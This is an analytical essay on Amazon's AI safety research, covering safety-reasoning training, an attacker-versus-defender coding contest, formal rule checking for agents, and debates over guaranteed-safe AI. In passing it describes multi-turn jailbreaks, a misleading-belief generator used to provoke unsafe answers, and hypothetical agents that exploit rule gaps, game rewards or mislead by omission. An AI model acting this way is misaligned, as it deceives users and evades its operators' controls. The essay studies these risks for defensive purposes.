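Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* mentions more than 500 research papers behind the company's work on responsible AI, which covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. *Publications*, Amazon Science's index of the company's research in every field, lists 4,672 items.

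### Sorting the papers

Amazon Science's *The 10 most viewed publications of 2025* is a convenient sample because reader views determined what was included. However, the list draws on all of Amazon's research, and most of it has nothing to do with safety.

Eight works from 2025 and 2026 that Amazon published or co-wrote are more relevant. All are about the safety or correctness of language models or their output, and they came up in searches for Amazon's work on automated reasoning, alignment and Nova's safety. Three use logic: the ARc paper, VeriCoT and SWE-Proof. Two, by Krishna and colleagues, evaluate Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, from Amazon Science, estimates how often attacks on a chatbot succeed. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between attackers and defenders. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage,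 Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) is about training models to think through safety rules.

| Main subject | Ten most viewed, 2025 | Eight on language models, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness, red teaming and risk evaluation | 0 | 4 |
| Fairness and privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Safety training | 0 | 1 |
| Model goals or deception | 0 | 0 |
| Safety policy | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 0 |

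The policy document is Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. The other seven are three reports on Nova models, two papers on warehouse robots, one on the statistics of A/B tests and one on simulated users for testing websites. The Nova reports are hard to classify because they mention safety measures but mainly describe products.

Neither of the two papers on formal methods among the ten is about AI safety. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* describes how AWS replaced the software that decides whether to allow a request to its cloud. The team wrote the new version in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, and translated it into Java. Before switching over in 2024, they compared its behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from real use.

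The other paper trains neural networks to help prove properties of hardware and software. In this field, "safety" means that a system never does something it shouldn't, while "liveness" means that it eventually does what it should. A keyword search for "safety" would probably count this paper, although it has no bearing on whether a chatbot is safe.

Some of the eight are also hard to classify. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* uses the formal-methods terms "certify" and "specification" for a statistical method. A specification is a way of drawing conversations at random, and the certificate is a 95% confidence interval for the share of those conversations in which an attack succeeds. If an attack succeeded in 10 of 50 conversations, the interval would run from about 10% to 34%. This is more useful than a success rate alone, but it does not rule out failures and covers only the chosen kind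 of conversation. Amazon applied the method to Nova Premier and to other companies' models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

VeriCoT could count as a training paper, because it also uses the checker's results to train a small model. The evaluation of Nova Premier could count as a study of deception, because METR searched the simulation logs for signs of deception. If both were reclassified this way, two of the eight papers would be on formal methods and three on training, goals or deception. The claim that Amazon favours formal methods over alignment therefore depends on how one classifies these two papers.

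The eight papers also came from searches on particular topics, so they are a poor guide to proportions. None of them covers fairness, for example, but Amazon certainly works on it. Even if the eight were a random sample, finding none on goals or deception would be compatible with a true share of up to 31% of Amazon's safety papers. A better method would be to draw 200 safety papers at random from Amazon's index and have two people sort them independently. If none of the 200 dealt with goals or deception, the true share would very likely be below 1.5%.

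Amazon Science's *NeurIPS 2025* lists five sessions that Amazon staff gave at the expo of a leading machine learning conference, two of them relevant to AI safety. One presented CausalFairness, a free software library for detecting discrimination. Ordinary fairness measures compare outcomes between groups, whereas this library is meant to test whether a person's sex or race caused a different outcome. The other showed how Amazon Q, a chatbot for AWS customers, uses automated reasoning. When the chatbot writes commands for a customer's cloud account, software checks each one against a logical model before it runs and suggests corrections until it passes. The remaining three sessions were about chess, supply chains and a fast type of model for robots.

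### Teaching a model to think about safety rules

The paper by Kumarage and colleagues is the best evidence against the claim. They all worked on Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team, and their method changes how a model tends to respond, which makes it alignment research in the ordinary sense.

In standard safety training, a model that learns only from examples of safe answers may pick up superficial habits. It might refuse to explain how to kill a Python program because the question contains the word "kill", yet answer a dangerous request phrased in an unusual way. One remedy is to train the model on examples that include the reasoning, so it learns to consider which rule applies and why. But writing thousands of such examples by hand is expensive, and a language model that writes them alone can reason badly.

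The researchers' method, AIDSAFE, has language models write the examples together:

1. One model works out what the user might want, including any harmful purpose.
2. A model drafts a chain of reasoning and an answer that follow a set of written policies.
3. Two copies take turns correcting and extending the draft until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.
4. A final model, the refiner, removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or contrary to the policies.

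The five policies covered hate and violence, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and being helpful and respectful. AIDSAFE leaves such policies in plain English and trains the model to apply them, whereas ARc would have to turn them into formulas.

The researchers used Mixtral 8x22B, an openly available model, to produce 5,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts. They added 5,000 examples for general prompts and used 9,000 of the 10,000 to train two small open models: Mistral 7B, which had no earlier safety training, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which did. For comparison, they also trained both models on the safe answers that came with the original datasets, without any reasoning.

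The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every row. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into answering something it should refuse.

| | Mistral, untrained | Mistral, safe answers | Mistral, AIDSAFE | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, safe answers | Qwen, AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, BeaverTails | 76.0 | 79.6 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| Safe responses, WildChat (real users' prompts) | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
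| Safe responses to jailbreaks | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Harmless questions not refused | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| Correct answers to general questions | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

"Untrained" here means without the extra training. Mistral improved greatly, even on the WildChat prompts, which came from a different source than the extra training data. It also resisted jailbreaks much better, although that data included none. The drawbacks were minor, except that it refused more harmless questions.

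The results for Qwen are more mixed. It was already safe on ordinary harmful prompts, so the main benefit was against jailbreaks, where unsafe responses fell from about 27% to 5%. But Qwen lost 15 percentage points on general questions and refused 6.4% of harmless ones, up from 0.8%. Kumarage and colleagues call the loss of usefulness "minimal", which isn't a fair description of Qwen's results. Training on the plain safe answers did even more damage, so the cause may be the retraining itself rather than the safety reasoning. Amazon would need to establish the cause before using the method on a finished product, which would presumably resemble Qwen more than Mistral.

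When a single model wrote the training examples instead of a group, the trained models were about as safe but refused many more harmless questions. The discussion between models therefore seems to have reduced overcaution more than it improved safety.

Another language model, ShieldGemma, classified the responses as safe or unsafe, so its mistakes affect all the safety figures. Even after AIDSAFE training, about one in 20 responses to jailbreaks was unsafe, so a company could not rely on the training as a barrier the way it can rely on a refund limit. However, the training helps prevent insulting answers, which a refund limit does not address.

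### Making bad examples on purpose

Kumarage and colleagues also worked on preference training, which needs pairs of good and bad responses. Even the worst responses from their trained Mistral model mostly followed the policies, so there was little difference between the good and bad responses to learn from.

The researchers solved this with an "ear-whisperer", a language model that writes misleading beliefs to put before a prompt. A made-up example is "The user is a licensed expert, so the usual rules don't apply." The trained model then reasons its way to a worse response, which becomes the bad half of the pair. Over 100 rounds, the researchers kept the beliefs that did most to produce unsafe responses. The two responses in each resulting pair differed far more in how well they followed the policies. The method works less well on models with strong safety training because they are harder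 to mislead.

This is close to the study of deception, but not quite the same. The refiner removes deceptive reasoning from the training examples, and the ear-whisperer produces some on purpose. In both cases, the deception is in text that the researchers can inspect. The five measures in the table don't test whether the trained model would mislead someone when it had something to gain. As with VeriCoT, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, even if it is good.

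### A contest between attackers and defenders

The Nova AI Challenge brought university researchers into Amazon's safety work. Of the ten teams in its Trusted AI track, five built programs that automatically attack AI coding assistants, and five built assistants meant to withstand them. In tournaments, the attack programs tried to get the assistants to misbehave over several turns of conversation.

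A conversation is a harder test than a single prompt because an assistant that refuses to write a program for stealing passwords may still write it in five innocent-looking pieces. Both sides in the contest also had to adapt, since a defence that worked in one tournament could fail against a new attack in the next. Amazon built a coding model from scratch as the teams' starting point, ran the tournaments and supplied annotated data between tournaments.

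Sahai and colleagues report that the teams developed new methods for multi-turn jailbreaks, for filters and for training assistants to reason about safety. The training methods are broadly similar to AIDSAFE. The summary of the report gives no success rates for attacks or defences, so it doesn't show whether the assistants became safer over the contest or the attackers improved faster.

Some of the teams' work is public. *RedCoder* (2025), which Amazon funded through the challenge, presents a system that uses several turns of conversation to lead coding models into writing code with security holes. The researchers tested it on publicly available models. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a system that plans automated attacks adaptively, and cites Amazon's report on the challenge. Such papers are part of the research Amazon supports, but they carry the universities' names, so a count of Amazon's own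 papers would miss them.

### How outsiders rate Amazon's disclosure

The best-known outside rating is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, which scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Amazon. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Amazon was one of seven companies that submitted their own reports. Amazon's report covered Nova Premier. The Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six companies, including Anthropic.

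The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The researchers made several questions stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did disclose much less than before.

A high transparency score wouldn't mean that a model is safe. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon gets a point for disclosing how it obtains its training data, which it licenses, collects from the web, generates with models and has people create. A company could get the same point for a model with no safety training.

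*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) looks for public evidence that companies did what they had promised the US government. Amazon gets credit for testing its models with internal red teams, protecting their weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and publishing Nova's capabilities and limitations. It gets no credit for giving its trust and safety teams more power, because the researchers found evidence only of staff training. Nor does it get credit for supporting AI research on society's greatest challenges, because they considered its services for drug development and energy use to be ordinary business.

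The assessment gives either full marks or none. Amazon gets full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio because, according to the assessment, Nova can't produce audio. But in the same year, Amazon published a report on Nova Sonic, which generates speech. Someone would have to check whether Nova Sonic's speech is watermarked.

Both ratings give a company credit for disclosing what it does. Amazon would get the same credit for internal red teaming whether its testers found every serious flaw or very few.

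### Why papers are an imperfect guide

Amazon may well do alignment research that it doesn't publish, since details of a successful attack could help attackers and a method that improves Nova could help competitors. It may also publish good methods that it never uses. Kumarage and colleagues tested AIDSAFE on other organisations' models, so their results don't show that Nova went through the same training.

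Some of the research Amazon pays for appears under other names. In its answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, Amazon lists awards and joint centres with universities, including the University of Southern California and MIT, as ways of supporting work on alignment techniques. However, Amazon uses "alignment" broadly, and its account of Nova's training applies the word to ordinary fine-tuning and human feedback. That includes teaching a chatbot to be polite, and doesn't require anyone to investigate what the chatbot would do unobserved.

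Commercial interests also influence what gets written. ARc and Greenlight are products, so a paper about logical checks can also advertise them, while a paper showing that a model deceives people would be awkward for a company that sells the model. Amazon Science's *Trusted AI Symposium 2026*, a call for research posters for an event in January 2026, gives priority to work that discusses, evaluates or uses Nova. This could usefully encourage outsiders to look for Nova's faults, but it also favours Amazon's products over questions that concern every model.

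Anthropic's research should be counted separately from Amazon's. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its Claude models, and Anthropic studies deception and hidden goals in some depth. AWS customers who use Claude may benefit from that research, but it doesn't show that Amazon has examined Nova in the same way.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone with the right software can check Amazon's proofs. The experiments behind ARc's accuracy are harder to check because, although the ARc paper is detailed, its altered test questions aren't public. The authorization engine raises a similar difficulty, because the 10¹⁵ samples came from AWS's own production systems.

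AIDSAFE is easier to check because Kumarage and colleagues released their training examples, and the models they trained and the prompts they tested are available to other researchers. A university group with a few graphics processors could train Qwen on the same data and find out whether the 15-point loss on general questions is avoidable. It could also test how the trained model behaves when given an agent's tools and a reason to lie, which the paper does not do.

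## Whether verified rules make a model safe

AWS tells customers that they can trust an agent because a solver has proved something about its rules. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The written rules forbid everything that must not happen.
2. The formal version forbids everything that the written rules forbid.
3. Every action that the rules concern passes through the check.
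4. The facts supplied to the check are true.
5. The solver works correctly, and so does the software that enforces the rules.

The conclusion is that the system never does what the rules forbid.

An agent cannot pay a refund that the written rules forbid if the formal version of the rules is faithful, the call goes through the gateway with the true amount, and the gateway works correctly. For example, if the written rules forbid a $900 refund, the formal version forbids it too, and the gateway blocks the call.

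Oddly, this reasoning never uses the premise that the rules forbid everything that must not happen. A system can obey a bad set of rules as reliably as a good one. Customers need that premise for the stronger conclusion they actually care about, which is that no harm occurs. Let H be the set of harmful actions, W those that the written rules forbid, F those that the formal rules forbid on the true facts, and B those that the gateway blocks. The whole argument is then:

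H ⊆ W ⊆ F ⊆ B

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. A gateway that blocks every action satisfies the formula, so a company also has to check that its agent can do its job.

### What anyone has proved

The table gives the status of each premise for Amazon's tools.

| Premise | Status | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid everything that must not happen | Assumed | The judgment of the people who approve them |
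| The formal version is faithful | Tested | Example cases and, in ARc, agreement between translations of the conversation |
| Every relevant action passes the check | Mostly assumed | The customer's network and permission settings, parts of which a solver can check |
| The facts are true | Assumed | Whatever tools, records and users report |
| The solver and the enforcement work | Partly proved, partly tested | For Cedar, Lean proofs about a model of the language and random tests of the program that makes the decisions |

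On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Cook says the hardest part of the work is getting the specification right. He gives the example of auditors, who often require a company to encrypt all data at rest. That requirement leaves open whether a cipher from a cereal box counts as encryption, and whether data is at rest if it keeps circling the world's networks and never reaches a disk. The formula depends on the answers, and no solver can work out which ones the auditors had in mind.

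Platzer objects that nobody can be certain of a translation from English, so testing the translation is probably the best anyone can do. Translation errors almost certainly explain the wrong answers that ARc approved in its main test.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a check can't be bypassed. Kathleen Fisher led a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter in sealed compartments. The engineers proved that a message from the ground could reach the mission computer only through an authenticated and encrypted channel. A team of hired attackers then put whatever code they liked in the camera's compartment and tried to crash the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The attackers repeatedly crashed the camera software, but the pilots noticed nothing unusual. To get similar assurance for an agent, a company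 would have to show that the agent has no second gateway, leaked password or direct connection to a database. Greenlight's documentation leaves this to the customer. With ARc, the customer's own application also has to do the blocking.

Even software that has been proved correct can depend on a false assumption. Fisher recalls that CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, at first relied on incorrect assumptions about its parser. Its developers fixed this in a later version.

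If each of the five premises had a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 10%, even though the deduction is flawless. A perfect solver would remove only part of the doubt about the last premise.

### From a safe system to a safe model

None of the five premises mentions the language model. If they proved that the model was safe, they would prove the same about any replacement, including one trained to steal from customers. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about the model, the rules and the gateway working together, but it can't show that the model itself is safe.

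A company can conclude that the model itself is safe only if it also assumes that the model behaves acceptably wherever the rules leave it a choice. Four cases show how much this assumption has to cover.

An AI agent can follow verified rules and still cause a harm that no rule covers. According to Faye, Greenlight recommended that an airline adopt a rule against leaving passengers stranded, and then proved that the rule holds. Suppose the airline's agent rebooks a mother on an evening flight and her eight-year-old on one the next morning. Both have seats, so the agent has arguably stranded neither of them. Denying actions by default wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs permission to rebook passengers to do its job.

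Cook imagines a magical tool that can answer any question about a program with complete reliability. Even after 5,000 reassuring answers, the 5,001st could reveal something the program's owner doesn't like. If an airline notices that its agent has separated a family while rebooking them, it can add a rule that keeps children with their parents, and a solver can check that rule every time the agent's permissions change. Cook expects security incidents to improve later systems in a similar way. Adding rules after an incident is a good way to deal with mistakes that can be corrected, such as a bad rebooking, but not with irreversible harm.

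An instruction such as "use good judgment with upset customers" cannot be faithfully translated into formal rules. A shop can replace it with rules that software can check. For example, the agent must apologise, may offer up to $50 in credit, and must transfer the customer to a person after a second complaint. But the agent could follow all of these rules and still show poor judgment, such as by offering store credit to someone whose funeral flowers arrived a day late.

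Such substitutes get worse when a system is strongly optimized to satisfy them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the shop rewarded its agent for avoiding second complaints, the agent might learn to end conversations before customers could complain again.

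Cook suggests that the last rule in a set can be to ask a person ("What does Steve say?"). Software can enforce this by refusing an unusual refund until Steve approves it. The proof then guarantees that Steve approved the refund, but whether the decision was good depends on his judgment.

The third case is an agent that uses permitted actions for a goal its operator doesn't share. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent place orders of up to $10,000 with any of three approved suppliers. The agent favours the most expensive one, perhaps because of a hidden instruction in that supplier's catalogue or because of something it learned in training. Every order is within the rules. If the company adds a rule that the agent must choose the lowest quote, the agent can specify the order so narrowly that only that supplier can fill it.

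A model that only makes mistakes will occasionally run into a gap in the rules, but a model with its own goal may look for gaps. The same rules can therefore protect a company well from the first model and badly from the second. To know how far it can rely on its rules, the company has to know something about the model's goals, which alignment researchers study.

An answer can obey a policy and still mislead. Suppose a traveller asks an insurer's chatbot whether the premium plan covers lost luggage, and the chatbot replies that it covers up to $1,000. The answer is true, and ARc would label it Valid. But the standard plan has the same cover, so the answer could lead the traveller to pay more for the premium plan unnecessarily.

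ARc can't detect this kind of omission because of how entailment works:

If M ∧ P ⊨ C₁ ∧ C₂, then M ∧ P ⊨ C₁.

If the policy and the facts prove two claims together, they also prove the first one alone. A chatbot can therefore leave any claim out of a Valid answer, and the rest will still be Valid. ARc does flag an answer that promises leave without mentioning a required form, because that promise is stronger than the policy supports. But omitting an insurer's standard plan doesn't make a claim about its premium plan too strong. The insurer could require the chatbot to compare the plans, but it couldn't write a rule for everything a customer might want to know.

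### Limits that hold whatever the model wants

Amazon's tools can be valuable even if nobody knows whether the model is safe. In the keynote that Mzekandaba reports, Garman treated trust as the practical question of whether a company is willing to let its agents do complex work on their own, such as moving money, booking flights and handling customer data. A bank that limits each of its agent's transfers to $10,000 can answer part of this question without a theory of the agent's goals.

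This independence from the model is the strongest point in Amazon's favour. Nobody can reliably read a large model's goals from its weights, and a model can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Companies are already giving agents real work, so they need protection that doesn't depend on solving these problems first. The helicopter had this kind of protection. Its designers didn't have to understand the hostile code in the camera's compartment, because nothing that code did could interfere with the flight controls.

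People can also challenge a written rule. Cook gives the example of someone who wants to build a small house in their backyard in Portland, Oregon, where the zoning rules are complicated. If a logical check rejected the plan, it could identify the rule responsible, and the owner could try to persuade the city that the rule was unfair. The city could then test a proposed new rule on old enquiries to see which answers would change. This would be much harder if the answers came from a language model that had learned the zoning rules in training.

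Cook also claims less on the podcast than AWS does in its advertising. He says that proofs raise assurance but never bring it to 100%. AWS offers other safeguards besides proof. According to Faye, it pairs Greenlight with a safety framework called Trust in Depth, whose four dimensions are scope, know, bound and observe.

Cook also gives a reason for caution, observing that "every safety technology just allows us to push even harder", much as people drive faster in safer cars. AWS sells Greenlight so that companies can give agents more to do on their own. If the rules prevent half of an agent's harmful actions and the company then gives it three times as much work, the total harm rises by 50%. The extra work may still leave the company better off, but people outside the company may bear much of the harm.

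### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to use proof on a much larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their proposal guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests can find failures but can't show that none are left, especially if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
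- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The airline example shows why a world model matters. A storm can ground every plane, so no program can guarantee that passengers will never be stranded. Greenlight must have proved something about the agent's calls, perhaps that the agent never cancels a booking before it has a replacement. To prove anything about what happens to passengers, it would need a model of the weather, the crews and the empty seats. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a verifier without a world model can check an AI's outputs but not their consequences.

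The researchers rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. They don't rate Amazon's products, but most of those products fit the descriptions fairly well.

Amazon's tools do best on verification, which is scored from 0 to 10. A solver's proof that no request breaks a rule belongs at level 9 because it reduces the probability of failure to zero, relative to the model it uses. Benchmarks like those Amazon ran on Nova are at level 2, for standardised tests. ARc is harder to place because it combines a solver's proof with a translation that Amazon has tested but not proved correct.

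The scale for specifications goes up to 7. Handwritten Cedar rules are at level 3, which covers limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. Level 7 would be a complete formal account of everything people might want in every situation. The written policies that Kumarage and colleagues trained models to apply are similar to level 2, a specification in ordinary language that an AI interprets.

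Greenlight mostly lacks a world model. A rule about the size of a refund call hardly needs one, because the rule holds whatever happens outside the gateway. But without a general model of how an agent's actions affect people, Greenlight can't prove that those actions are harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. With Greenlight, each company approves its own rules, and the people those rules affect may have no say.

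World models can be wrong too, and a footnote in the proposal shows how much this matters. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system proved safe relative to that model should then meet its specification with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Garman's calculation about agents' mistakes uses the same formula. If the model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of success in the real world. The true chance could be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But a company may not gain much by replacing an unreliable agent with a proof based on an unreliable model.

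In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the more ambitious argument that proof is the only path to controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, since even the most intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. In their plan, an AI would have to supply a proof with every program it writes or risky action it proposes, and secure hardware would refuse to run the program or carry out the action without a valid one. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a small, simple program can check it, and the result doesn't depend on the AI's motives. They want such checks in drones, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI.

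AWS's gateway is a modest version of this. The agent doesn't supply a proof, because the gateway can easily check a refund against a limit itself. Amazon's proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine also cover a small part of the verified computer system that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. But Amazon doesn't appear to offer chips that run only certified AI, and no standard exists for such chips to follow.

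### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson published a long critique of both proposals in 2024. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to it and to a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. An engineer can prove that a model of a drone never crashes, but the real drone has worn parts and flies in gusts that the model leaves out. Ammann replies that a model can be vague and still be correct. If a machine is safe at any temperature below 50 degrees, the model only has to establish that the temperature will stay below 50. Such a model deliberately allows for more possibilities than can occur.

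A cautious model may allow so many possibilities that nothing useful follows from it, though this problem barely arises for refund limits. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that researchers can avoid the problem and verify safety properties that matter. Another commenter asks what a cautious but useful model of human psychology would look like. That question is hard to answer, and such a model would have to cover dangers like an AI that persuades people to do harmful things.

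Dickson argues that nobody could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous, because predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the whole human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann proposes a simpler test than simulating a body, in which software would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus couldn't infect anyone. Ammann accepts that this test would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as a gene for a toxin.

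Omohundro gives a simpler answer in the comments. The machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had already approved, so the software would only have to compare each request with a list. That check is as easy to verify as a refund limit. The board would still have the hard task of judging which sequences are dangerous, and the machine would make any dangerous sequence the board approved by mistake. This seems the more practical of the two proposals, and it resembles how AWS's gateways use approved tools and permit rules.

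Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough detail about the world to run these models. Ammann replies that exact predictions need exact data, but an upper limit can hold for a range of starting conditions.

Another dispute concerns how much the advocates promise. Dickson reads them as claiming a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that Dalrymple and colleagues don't require this, because their specifications can allow a small probability of harm. That correction is fair, but Dickson's complaint better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about AI that provably never lies or escapes.

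Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. An inspector could check every line of a proof about a synthesis machine and still not know whether somebody had altered the machine's circuits. AWS's customers face a milder form of this problem, because they have to trust that Amazon's data centres run the software it has verified.

Ammann says the approach suits power grids and supply chains but isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. He also says it tries to contain a powerful AI so that people can still use its answers, rather than change the AI's goals. ARc can work with chatbots because it checks for agreement with one policy, which is a much smaller task than making a conversation safe.

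Ammann suggests a defence against an AI that hides its own purposes in correct answers. The verifier would have to prove that an answer is both correct and the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which is one bit of influence. The purchasing agent has much more freedom, because choosing one of three suppliers gives it about 1.6 bits per order, or nearly 1,600 bits over 1,000 orders. The company could write rules that determine the supplier every time, but an ordinary program could then do that part of the agent's job.

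Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood problems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but AI in general when explaining why it matters. Some of Amazon's announcements deserve the same criticism, because they support broad claims about trust in AI with proofs of much narrower claims.

### What has happened since

Dalrymple and Ammann have both directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government research agency ARIA. The programme was originally meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check its actions.

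In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for the plan to tools for modelling and proof.

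This bears on another of Dickson's objections, that AI would help too late. Dickson accepted that AI would probably get better at finding proofs. The main doubt was whether it would soon help people model the world and decide what to prove, and that doubt has held up better. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check.

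Ammann also now thinks early international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Cook's group at Amazon has done similar work for a decade. AWS has begun selling a gatekeeper to companies without an international agreement in place.

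Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". Others in the discussion of Ammann's reply point out that better security would make it harder for a hostile government to steal a powerful model. Both points are right, because a verified firewall can stop a thief from copying a model's weights but doesn't show whether the model is honest.

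### Why the proofs stop at the model

Amazon doesn't offer proofs about the weights of a large language model, and current methods are far from producing them. Researchers can prove useful properties of small networks. One method starts with a range of inputs and calculates the range of values that each neuron could produce. If every value in the output range is acceptable, the network is safe for all those inputs.

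These ranges can become much too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method doesn't track that the two outputs are equal, so it calculates a range from −1 to 1. If the ranges doubled in width unnecessarily at each of 30 layers, the last one would be about a billion times too wide. More elaborate methods track some of the relationships between neurons, but need more computation.

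An exact proof has a different problem, which is the number of cases a solver may have to check. A common type of neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for all others, so in the worst case the solver has to consider both possibilities for every neuron. With 300 neurons, that makes 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers can skip most of them, but large language models have millions of neurons and also use operations that are harder to analyse.

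Ammann's 2026 programme document says that even for a neural network controlling a power grid, directly proving that the grid stays stable may be infeasible. One alternative is to train a second network to find a certificate, such as a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls until the grid settles. Checking such a certificate can be much easier than finding it. This works because engineers can define a stable grid mathematically, but nobody has a similar definition of a harmless paragraph.

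Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most provably safe systems won't be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are too messy. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods and then turn those methods into ordinary programs that a computer can verify. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, Omohundro agrees that proofs about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are unlikely to be practical, and would leave such a network unverified and put a gatekeeper between it and the world, as AWS does.
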